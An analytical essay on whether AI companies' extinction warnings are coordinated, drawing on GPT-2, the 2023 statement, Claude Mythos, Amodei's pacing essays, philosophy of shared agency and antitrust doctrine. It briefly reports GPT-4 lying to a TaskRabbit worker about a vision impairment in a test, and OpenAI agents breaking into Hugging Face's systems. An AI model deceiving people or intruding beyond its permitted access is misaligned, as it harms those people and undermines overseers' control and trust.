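# Are AI companies' extinction warnings coordinated? Agreement, shared interest and the evidence that could tell them apart

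## The warnings and what critics say about them

Several AI companies have said publicly that AI could end humanity. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind signed a statement on "the risk of extinction from AI". Both companies have kept building and selling more capable systems. Some critics allege that the companies coordinate such warnings to make today's products look powerful and themselves look indispensable. Others think each company benefits from giving the same warning, so they have no need to coordinate. Defenders respond that the people who give the warnings believe them.

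An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but lose control of events for good. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, come up most in this dispute.

Their warnings puzzle people because a seller usually has good reason to play down a product's dangers, since fear puts off customers and brings in regulators. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Donald Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" in September 2026 and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning that AI is as bad as nuclear war*, objected instead that the companies giving the warning were building the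 technology themselves.

### What the companies said, and when

The usual starting point is GPT-2, a program that OpenAI trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but declined to release the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The post listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam, and did not mention extinction. OpenAI also called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The phrase "too dangerous to release", often attributed to OpenAI, does not appear in the post. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay asking the company to publish the model, uses the phrase to describe the press coverage.

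The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full GPT-2 model before the announcement while academics got no access, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. It also wanted a proper risk assessment and said OpenAI had provided only a list of bullet points. By March, KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) was discussing accusations that the company was seeking hype. Its author, a former OpenAI intern, had spent late 2016 searching the output of an earlier dialogue system for a single plausible sentence, and GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns shocked him. The technical advance therefore surprised at least one informed reader, though he knew some of the people involved, and his surprise doesn't establish whether the alarm was justified.

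According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI changed its position in May 2019 to what it called a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions at intervals, starting with one about 8% of the full size. Synced (2019) dates the full model's release to 5 November. OpenAI reported then that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and also that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had adapted the model to produce extremist propaganda. Critics still cite the episode as a false alarm. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) uses it against Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's research director at the time and now runs Anthropic. He signed the 2019 post along with Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic with him. A harmless outcome is what one would expect whether OpenAI had exaggerated the risk of a new technology or honestly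 overestimated it.

Two public appeals followed in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause or any particular law. The heads of all three companies signed this statement, and more than 350 executives and researchers had signed in total, according to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023).

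On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that was 27 years old in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company warned in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that if such abilities spread, the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, but had no plan to make the model generally available.

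The same announcement also served as a product launch. It claimed the highest scores of any model yet on a variety of coding tasks, and it said that partners who had used up their free credits would pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly attacked the announcement, while Simon Willison, a software developer who was not among the partners, thought the security risks credible and the restriction a reasonable trade-off. On 9 June Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, at double the price of its Opus models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that this came less than three months after the company had deemed no existing safeguards sufficient. The public version redirects risky requests to a weaker model.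 Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to sell models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. The June release fits that stated plan, but it also fits a marketing sequence, and the dates alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Calls to slow down came next, first in a letter from employees in July 2026 and then from a chief executive. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that, during a test in July, OpenAI's software agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his proposals: outside evaluators working permanently inside each lab, common limits among companies in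 democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with other governments. He did not ask for a halt. On the same day, Altman and Musk endorsed the idea of pacing.

Anthropic had by then confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* called the timing a commercial tension. The listing took place in November. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) added principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, as the Greek newspaper report *Anthropic* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026) relates. The appeals continued after the shares were sold, which counts slightly against the idea that their only purpose was to sell shares. This evidence is weak because a listed company still has an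 interest in its share price.

The dangers in these episodes differ a good deal, though people who speak of a long campaign about extinction tend to treat them as one. In 2019 the worry was spam and fake news, and in April 2026 it was hacking. Only the May 2023 statement is about extinction alone. Amodei's September essay comes closest to it in discussing the loss of control over AI systems, which he lists alongside cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption.

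### How a warning could help the company that gives it

Critics say that a warning about future AI can make the products a company sells now seem more important or more acceptable in four ways. The warning can advertise the products' power, draw attention away from harms that already exist, build support for rules that only large firms can meet, and present the makers as the only competent guardians of the technology.

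Griffin likened the 2023 statement to "a reverse marketing campaign". He wrote that most technology firms promise to change their customers' lives, while these firms claimed their product could end them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a smaller example. In a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television, GPT-4 could not solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, so it hired a person through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and lied that it had a vision impairment. Transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, show that researchers had instructed the model to hire someone, supplied the account, a false name and a credit card, and reminded it of the task when it lost track. OpenAI included the story in its system card, the document that describes a model's tests and failures,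 but left out these details.

The essay suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because this is "the best advertising money can't buy". This motive is a guess, and the essay qualifies it with "perhaps". The omission makes GPT-4 look more resourceful than the test showed, although the model did make up the excuse about its eyesight by itself.

The complaint about present harms is just as old. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch, whom Salon quoted in 2023, said AI executives happily banded together to talk about existential risk but were reticent about harms their tools were already causing. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the same point to the BBC in 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) repeats her examples, environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour. Griffin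 added that the comparison with pandemics makes the danger look like a natural event, when every dangerous AI system would be the product of a developer's choices. The argument works only if attention is scarce, so that someone who worries about extinction worries less about pay or pollution. The critics assume this in these remarks but do not test it.

The standard example of the criticism about rules also dates from 2023. Altman suggested at the White House that the government should license those it trusts to train AI models, and Emad Mostaque, then head of the smaller company Stability AI, replied that licences "are a kinda moat", meaning a barrier against competitors. The Conversation argued that rushed regulation would favour established companies and suffocate small and open-source developers. Economists call the general problem regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come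 to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. The New Indian Express uses this idea to answer Trump's question, citing the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this charge against the September 2026 proposals, saying they would burden newcomers with costs that only wealthy firms can bear. Amodei asked for regulation of "all US frontier AI companies", so a small firm might escape the rules until it came near the frontier. But it would also begin to threaten Anthropic and OpenAI at that point, so the charge still has some force.

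The guardian argument depends on a danger that nobody can avoid by abstaining, and Amodei's September essay describes one. He writes that if careful companies do not build the technology, humanity loses the benefits or authoritarian powers get it instead, but that building it too fast is reckless. He proposes a "middle way", with Anthropic as his example. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported Amodei's November claim that nothing defends better against carelessly made or misused AI than other AI systems. On this view, the remedy for dangerous AI is more AI from the right supplier. Yet Amodei also asks for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, whom a company would have little reason to invite in if it wanted the public simply to trust it. Rivals also cannot easily share the guardian claim, because a lab that presents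 itself as the careful one makes the others look careless.

### Three questions that people run together

Each of these arguments gives a reason to think that a warning benefits those who issue it. None of them shows that anybody planned it, alone or with others. Much of the dispute remains unresolved because the participants are answering different questions. The reactions that Salon collected in May 2023 are typical. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, disputed the risk itself, calling the claim that AI could cause extinction "BS". The writer Robert Bateman doubted that the signatories believed what they signed. He recalled that Altman had talked of leaving the European market over proposed rules on training data, and told people not to take the statement seriously. Lomas was struck that rival companies were speaking together at all, which raises the question of whether they planned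 the message jointly.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Griffin distrusted the companies' motives and still thought the danger "very real indeed". Astronomers who agreed to announce an approaching asteroid on the same day would be coordinating, but they would also be telling the truth. Several companies could each exaggerate a risk for profit without ever discussing it with one another. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, which is evidence about one forecast of danger but almost no evidence about whether rival companies later agreed on a message. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, noted that readings of Amodei's September essay ranged from "this is a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to the view that pacing is nowhere near enough. He then took the essay at face value, because he could look for flaws in the proposal without first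 deciding why Amodei wrote it.

The allegation of a joint strategy is an answer to the third question, whether the companies planned the message together. One can examine it without deciding whether the risk is real, but it is harder to ignore whether the heads of the labs believe the risk is real. If several of them each think that AI could kill everyone, they will say similar things without any plan. If their private papers showed that they did not think this, their similar public statements would need another explanation, and an agreement between them would be one possibility.

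## How agreement differs from shared interest and shared belief

Two groups can do the same thing even when only one of them has agreed to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives an example from the philosopher John Searle. People sitting in a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers performing a piece in the park. An onlooker would see no difference, but Searle says the runners' intentions differ. Each dancer runs because the group is performing, while each person caught in the rain runs to stay dry.

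Separate acts don't become a joint act just because the people involved know what each other is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) gives the example of two people who each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow and know of each other's plans, but don't yet intend to go together. The heads of the AI labs plainly know what their rivals say in public, but the fact that they continue to say similar things is not evidence of an agreement.

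### What coordination consists of

Coordination means that actors communicate, make commitments to one another, and each rely on the others' commitments when deciding how to act. They can communicate secretly or publicly, including through a go-between.

The undertaking is the hardest part for outsiders to see. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people start to act together only when each openly expresses a readiness to be jointly committed, and that nobody may then withdraw without the others' consent. Some philosophers find the rule about withdrawal too strict. *Shared Intentionality*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a looser sign of an undertaking, which is that a joint commitment entitles each party to rebuke the other for not doing its part. If one lab dropped a warning and the others complained that it had let them down, the labs probably had an understanding.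 The others may only have been watching it if they just adjusted their own plans.

On dependence, the philosopher Michael Bratman holds that two people who share an intention to paint a house must each intend that their plans fit together. If one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, they don't share an intention, because both plans cannot succeed. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) argues that people's ordinary ability to plan their own actions over time, with some additions, is enough to explain how they act together. If he is right, companies can coordinate without anything like a group mind. They don't need a common motive either. Legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even when each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable, and two labs could agree on a warning even if one wanted regulation and the other wanted publicity.

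Similar statements can also arise in several other ways. In a single-firm strategy, one company plans a message for its own benefit, without its rivals. Imitation takes less planning, because a company copies a message that worked for someone else. In conscious parallelism, rivals watch and match one another's conduct without agreeing to, and each considers how the others are likely to respond before it acts. Two petrol stations on opposite corners can keep the same price for years this way.

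Shared interest means that actors behave alike because each gains from the behaviour separately, without any agreement. Searle imagines business-school graduates who have learned from Adam Smith that selfishness helps humanity. Each tries to get rich, thinking that this is how to do his part. They have the same aim and the same theory of how their efforts add up, but they are not cooperating. Shared belief means that actors say the same thing because each thinks it is true, often having learned it from the same people.

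Finally, several speakers may get the same words from a common source. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), a U.S. Supreme Court case, twenty-four railroads and an association of their presidents used a public relations firm to campaign against the trucking industry. The railroads paid the firm to prepare material that appeared to express the spontaneous views of independent people and civic groups. The groups sounded alike because their material came from one firm, which the railroads had agreed to hire. The Center for AI Safety also supplied one text to many signatories in May 2023, though it did so openly. A common text shows that someone wrote it and others accepted it, but not whether the signatories made any promises to one another.

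### Four warnings in one week

Asking whether a company would still send the message if its rivals stayed silent helps to tell these accounts apart. Suppose four labs, A to D, all warn within one week that AI could help someone make a new pathogen. The public sees four similar posts, but any of the following could have happened beforehand.

| What happened beforehand | Account | Would Lab D have warned if the others had stayed silent? |
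|---|---|---|
| The four chief executives talk by phone, and each promises to publish if the others do. | Coordination | No, and it could complain if another lab backed out. |
| Lab D spends months planning a warning to accompany a product launch. Reporters then ask the other labs about the danger, and they answer. | Single-firm strategy | Yes. |
| Lab A's warning gets admiring press coverage, and Lab D's publicity team copies it. | Imitation | No. |
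| Lab A publishes because it expects that its rivals will not dare to look careless. They see the post and match it. Nobody promises anything. | Conscious parallelism | No. Lab A might also have kept quiet if it had expected silence. |
| Congress is about to vote on a licensing law that would help all four labs. | Convergent interest | Yes, as long as the law would still help it. |
| On Monday a journal publishes an experiment that frightens scientists at every lab. | Shared belief | Yes, perhaps even at some cost to its sales. |
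| A non-profit sends every lab the same draft, and each signs without asking who else has. | Common source | Yes, but it would not have warned without the draft. |

If the answer is no, Lab D's conduct depended on its rivals, but that is also true of imitation and conscious parallelism. Lab D was coordinating if it relied on a promise, but not if it relied only on what it could see the others doing or guess that they would do.

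If a lab would have issued its warning without an agreement, no agreement is needed to explain the warning, but there may still have been one. Lab D's chief executive, for example, may have promised on the phone to say something she would have said anyway. It then helps to ask whether the lab would otherwise have published that week, in those words and with that request to Congress. Executives who all meant to warn the public eventually could still have agreed on the date.

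The test also fails to separate shared belief from convergent interest, since a lab would speak alone under either. To tell them apart, something other than the rivals' conduct has to change. If Congress dropped the licensing law, a lab that feared the pathogen would still have a reason to warn, but a lab that wanted only the law would not. If other scientists showed that the experiment was wrong, the lab that feared the pathogen should worry less, while the lab that wanted the law would look for another argument.

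Real cases can also mix the accounts. The non-profit in the last row might tell each lab that the other three will sign if it does. It would then be passing promises between the labs, which would be coordinating without speaking directly. American courts have long accepted that an agreement can form in roughly this way. *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) describes a 1939 Supreme Court case about film distributors. The Court held that the distributors did not need a prior agreement among themselves, and that it was enough that each took part knowing that somebody had proposed or invited concerted action.

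We can't observe whether each chief executive would have signed the May 2023 statement on extinction if the others hadn't, so the best available evidence comes from occasions when a company issued a warning alone. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview, which shows that both companies will publish some warnings without a rival's support. But those warnings were about misuse and hacking, and each came with news of the company's own model. They are weaker evidence about whether the same people would have signed a sentence about extinction if no competitor had.

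### Joint, planned and sincere are different things

A message is joint if several actors coordinate it, and separate otherwise. It is planned if someone works it out in advance for its effect, and sincere if the speakers believe it. Every combination of these is possible, though people often assume that a joint message must be planned and that a planned message must be insincere.

People who sincerely believe a warning can still have a strong reason to coordinate it. Doctors who discover that a drug is harming their patients may agree to announce it on the same day, because each fears that the manufacturer will sue whoever speaks first. A lab could be in a similar position if it believed that AI was dangerous but expected to lose customers to any rival that kept quiet. It would need an agreement more than a cynical lab that expected the warning to increase sales.

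If the same labs thought the danger absurd and agreed to frighten Congress with it, their message would be joint, planned and insincere, which is the strongest form of the critics' allegation. The railroads' campaign is a documented case of something close to this, since it was joint and planned and deceived people about who was speaking. The trial court did not expressly find any particular part of the content false, but it said the railroads took "a dramatic fragment of truth" and distorted it by emphasis and repetition. The railroads' managers may well have believed that heavy trucks wrecked the roads. Because a speaker can be honest about a danger but dishonest about its size or about who paid for the message, a charge of insincerity has to specify what the speaker was dishonest about.

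A marketing director who invents a danger to sell a product needs no accomplice, and has reason to avoid one who might talk or claim a share of the benefit. Such a warning is planned and insincere, but the company makes it without coordinating with others. A company can also plan a sincere warning on its own, for example if it thinks its new model is dangerous and spends weeks preparing the announcement. Anthropic certainly planned the Mythos announcement, which came with a list of partners and a price, so the dispute is only about whether the announcement was sincere.

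Unplanned messages are common in interviews. One executive, asked about the future, might admit a fear she has had for years. Another might exaggerate on the spot to make his product sound impressive. They act separately, and only the first is sincere. A joint message can also be unplanned. For example, when two executives on a conference panel are asked about an open letter, one might offer to sign it if the other will, and she might agree immediately. They might mean it or just want the applause.

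A financial interest in a belief doesn't show that someone is only pretending to hold it. But agreement, interest and belief do affect one another in practice. A joint message usually takes some planning, and people who all say something they privately reject are less likely to have arrived at it independently than people who believe it.

### Where antitrust law draws the line

American courts have tried for decades to tell agreement from independent choice. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids a "contract, combination . . . , or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, but companies that reach the same decision independently do not break it. The plaintiffs in a pending suit against four AI companies rely on this distinction. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down,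 only to an agreement to do so.

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet customers sued four regional companies that had grown out of the old AT&T monopoly, alleging that they had conspired to obstruct new competitors and stay out of one another's territories. The complaint described similar conduct by all four but did not identify who had agreed to what, when or where. The Court ordered the suit dismissed, holding that a complaint needed facts suggesting an actual agreement, not just parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy.

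The Court's reasoning resembles the counterfactual test. A new law required the companies to share their networks with newcomers at wholesale prices, so each had its own reason to resist. Quoting a lower court, the justices said each would have resisted "regardless of the actions of the other ILECs" (the other established local companies). They also thought it natural that the companies, which were used to being monopolies, stayed out of neighbouring territories, each "sitting tight, expecting their neighbors to do the same thing".

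That expectation is a form of conscious parallelism, which the Court, quoting one of its earlier decisions, called "not in itself unlawful". Courts have applied the rule to restraint as well as to price. The law firm Severson summarises a case about three makers of DRAM, a type of computer memory. When DRAM was oversupplied and prices were falling, Samsung slowed its production growth first, and its two smaller competitors followed a month later. The court concluded that they had probably followed the market leader, and that the sequence did not suggest a prior agreement.

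*Twombly* sets a standard for starting a lawsuit, so a dismissal under it does not prove that there was no agreement. The justices wanted to spare companies the expense of discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant internal documents, unless the plaintiffs had good reason to expect evidence of an agreement. A judge who dismisses a complaint under this standard has not seen those documents. Some complaints do pass. The Second Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, revived a suit against Sony BMG and others because the complaint contained enough facts to suggest an agreement.

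Kovacic and colleagues add that the Supreme Court's demand for strong evidence is partly a response to heavy penalties. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case automatically receive three times their damages, so a mistaken finding of conspiracy is expensive. A journalist or historian does not award damages and can reasonably call an agreement likely on evidence that a court would reject. The legal distinction between agreeing and merely acting alike is also unclear, because another formula that courts use, "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", could describe companies that only watch and match one another.

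### Plus factors, and whether they work for messages

A plus factor is a fact beyond parallel conduct that makes an agreement more likely than independent choice. Kovacic and colleagues list the main ones and complain that courts rarely explain which should count for more. They would rank the factors by how much more likely each is with collusion than without it, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio. Courts developed the factors mainly in pricing cases, where they can usually assume that a company wants profit. An extinction warning may be motivated by profit or by real fear, so several of the factors are weaker evidence of agreement here.

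The most important evidence of agreement is conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. A shop that raises its prices alone loses customers, so if every shop raises them for no visible reason, they may have agreed to. A promise to slow down is similar, since a lab that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. A warning is harder to classify. If it frightens customers away, it hurts a lab that warns alone, so shared warnings may be evidence of agreement. If it advertises the product's power, a lab gains by warning even when its rivals don't. And if the head of the lab is sincerely afraid, she may accept the loss without a promise from anyone. Inferring agreement from sacrifice works for prices because sellers rarely give up money on principle. For warnings, the inference depends on whether the labs' leaders are sincere, which is what people dispute.

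Opportunities to confer are weaker evidence of agreement. The telephone companies in *Twombly* belonged to the same trade associations, but the justices didn't find this persuasive. They joked that Adam Smith might be surprised to see his remark about tradesmen conspiring used to make his pin-maker hire lawyers merely for belonging to the same guild as a competitor and charging the same price. Executives and researchers at AI labs have plenty of contact, and several of Anthropic's founders used to work at OpenAI. But people also come to share beliefs through contact, so it is consistent with both agreement and shared belief. Kovacic and colleagues list a more demanding version of this factor, which requires evidence that the companies *created* an opportunity for regular communication. A private channel in which labs discussed their public statements would meet that standard much better than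 a safety conference.

Abrupt, simultaneous change can be strong evidence of agreement. Both sides in *Twombly* accepted that "complex and historically unprecedented changes in pricing structure" would support an inference of conspiracy if several competitors made them at the very same time for no other discernible reason. The equivalent for public statements would be four labs that had never mentioned a danger publishing the same detailed list of demands on the same morning, with nothing in the news to prompt it. Ruling out other reasons matters more for speech than for prices, because a chief executive can answer a rival's post in ten minutes and reporters may ask every lab about the same event on the same afternoon. In the DRAM case, a gap of a month suggested to the court that companies were following a leader. With public statements, a gap of an hour may be enough to suggest this. Drafts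 that the labs had exchanged before the first post would be much better evidence of agreement than the timestamps.

Courts also look for missing or contrived explanations. If sellers blame rising costs for a price increase when their costs have fallen, they may be hiding an agreement. A false reason for a warning is weaker evidence of agreement. It suggests that the speaker was insincere, but a company would need a false reason whether it was hiding its own marketing plan or a deal with its rivals.

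Extraordinary profits, another factor on the list, are hard to use here because warnings have no market price and an AI company's revenue can grow for many reasons. A related factor is a result that only concerted action can explain. Kovacic and colleagues cite a case in which suppliers to towns in Alabama raised their prices and profits while keeping the same distribution of municipal contracts year after year. An appeals court thought this was extremely unlikely unless the suppliers were communicating. The equivalent for messages could be rivals who never contradicted one another's exaggerations, even when doing so would win them customers. Altman's attack on the Mythos announcement does not fit this pattern, but it does not rule out coordination, since members of a cartel also quarrel.

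Leslie (2023) points out in *The Factor/Element Distinction in Antitrust Litigation* that plaintiffs don't have to establish any particular plus factor. In *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation*, Leslie (2021) criticised courts for considering each piece of evidence separately and giving it no weight if it was insufficient alone. His point also applies to messages. A phone call between two labs means little, and so does an unusual phrase that both use, but the phrase means more if it first appears the day after the call. Adding up factors can mislead, though, because one innocent cause, such as a safety conference, might explain the contact, the shared phrase and the timing. In the DRAM case, the court found that only one of the plaintiffs' eight plus factors weighed even slightly in their favour.

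Even complete proof of a joint message might not win an antitrust case. The truckers sued the railroads over their publicity campaign and won at trial, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 1961. It held that the Sherman Act does not stop people from joining together to persuade the government to pass or enforce a law, even if they intend to destroy a competitor and deceive the public about who is speaking. The Court left room for an exception where a campaign is a sham that covers direct interference with a competitor's business. AI companies could therefore agree to exaggerate the risk of extinction to obtain a favourable law without breaking the Sherman Act.

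## The case that the warnings are coordinated

Critics who think that AI companies plan their extinction warnings together usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. The companies' warnings are alike.
2. They came at about the same time.
3. They serve the companies that give them.
4. The people who give them are connected through jobs, donors and advocacy groups.
5. So the companies planned the warnings together.

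The events of May 2023 best fit the claim that the warnings are coordinated. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the heads of three competing companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, met President Biden that month to discuss regulating AI. Altman then told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong" and asked for regulation. In the week before the extinction statement, he and two other OpenAI executives published a blog post calling for cooperation among the leading AI makers and for an international body like the one that monitors nuclear technology. On 30 May all three chief executives signed the 22-word statement.

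Most critics don't conclude that the warnings are coordinated, though. Critics who worry about AI's current harms and those who oppose regulating AI disagree about the purpose of the warnings, and they often accuse different companies.

### Critics who say the warnings distract from present harms

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), an article for AlgorithmWatch, a group that reports on automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril argued that AI executives play up the dangers of their technology. Tobacco companies, by contrast, answered bad findings by asking for more research, and the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of accidents. In early 2023, he writes, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. He argues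 that talk of extinction made those problems look small and let the companies claim that only they could control what they had built.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is a change in official language. A US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 do not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril adds that Elon Musk had diverted attention before, when he promoted the hyperloop, a theoretical transport system, to stop a high-speed rail project in California.

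The statement probably did contribute to the change in language, since von der Leyen quoted it. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out between 2021 and 2023, and officials might have lengthened their list of risks anyway. The AI Act still became law in 2024. Kayser-Bril also complains that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 kept to it. This is a fair point against Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed that letter, so they broke no promise by carrying on.

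Emily Bender thinks fear of AI is itself advertising. She wrote on social media that "AI doomerism is also #AIhype", because software that could take over the world would have to be amazing. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna told KQED that people who promise an AI paradise and people who predict an AI catastrophe are two sides of the same coin. They make their case most fully in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. They call the talk of extinction a "maneuver" and accuse corporate labs of supporting it with research that outsiders can't check. OpenAI, for example, said GPT-4 could solve problems that weren't in its training data, but would not describe that data.

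The complaint about secrecy is valid whatever one thinks of the technology. Bender and Hanna also compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers, but that comparison has become much less convincing. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist who is just as suspicious of the companies, said in July 2026 that language models are "getting quite good" at finding security flaws.

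In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, Thickstun said that OpenAI's account of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face belonged to "the same messaging campaign that began with the announcement of GPT-2 in 2019". He said the explicit message is that the technology is dangerous, and the implicit one is that it is powerful and deserves large investments and a privileged position with regulators. A report for the AI Now Institute (2024) suggests why a company might want such a campaign. It says that crypto, Web3 and the metaverse had just collapsed, technology firms were laying people off, and the AI companies urgently needed something to sell. It argues that OpenAI above all told a story about a technology so powerful that it would soon have a life of its own.

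People made the same accusation about GPT-2 in 2019. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big, bad text generator?* quotes Matt Gardner, who took journalists' early access to the model as a sign that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, the accusation of a publicity stunt was the reaction that spread most on news sites and Twitter. Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, replied that the company wanted a discussion of how to assess such risks and who should do it. Five years later, according to Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark still attributed the decision to worries about misuse. By then he worked for a competitor and had less reason to defend OpenAI's publicity, though he was also defending his own conduct.

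Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI did, so OpenAI did not invent the incident. Few people noticed that first disclosure. Thickstun's supporters can argue that this proves their point, since the story took off only when OpenAI described the break-in as unprecedented. But confessing to a break-in is a risky way to advertise. Manoj Menon, who runs an advisory firm in Singapore, pointed out in Hindustan Times' *When the genie escaped the AI cage* that it invites police inquiries, upsets a partner and gives rivals free publicity. In Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, a security expert named Hutchins accused OpenAI both of real recklessness and of using the result for marketing, and he is probably right that a company can do both.

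Another problem with the idea of a single seven-year campaign is that Clark and Dario Amodei signed the GPT-2 announcement and then left OpenAI to found Anthropic. If OpenAI had a publicity method in 2019, some of the people who knew it best took it to a rival. That would explain why the two companies' warnings are similar even if the companies never consulted each other.

### Critics who say the warnings are meant to win regulation

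On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was answering a post by Clark, and he said Anthropic was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

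The quarrel seems to have started with SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more open about their work and protects employees who report problems. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support the bill. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, would prefer one federal standard and had supported a state law only because Congress had not acted. He also argued that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could help everyone, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine.

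Amodei replied a week later in a statement quoted in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). He complained of "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policy positions and said that he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance about encouraging helpful uses of AI and limiting harmful ones. This does not answer the charge about motive. Clark's point about thresholds does more to answer it, because a rule that exempts small companies can't burden them directly. Sacks also objected that different rules in different states would slow the whole industry down, and that objection doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

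Many of the people in the dispute had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in it. Musk, who took Sacks's side, runs a competing lab that Hoffman had left off his list of responsible companies.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, blamed a wider group, an "AI safety industrial complex" whose members, he said, were using their influence in California to "sneak in" laws for the whole country. He was alleging joint action by safety groups, not by AI companies.

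By September 2026, *The American Conservative* and the opinion newsletter Dossier were both using the word "cartel" for Amodei's proposals to slow down. Dossier alleges that rivals are working together. It describes a network of founders, employees and activists who want to control AI while posing as neutral experts. It says Amodei is trying to create a cartel and Altman is helping him "install this duopoly". It cites Altman's quick endorsement of Amodei's essay, his earlier support for an international AI regulator, and the social circle it expects the outside evaluators to come from. It also reports that Vance asked why the largest companies were begging for regulation and suggested the campaign might be a "Trojan horse" for established firms.

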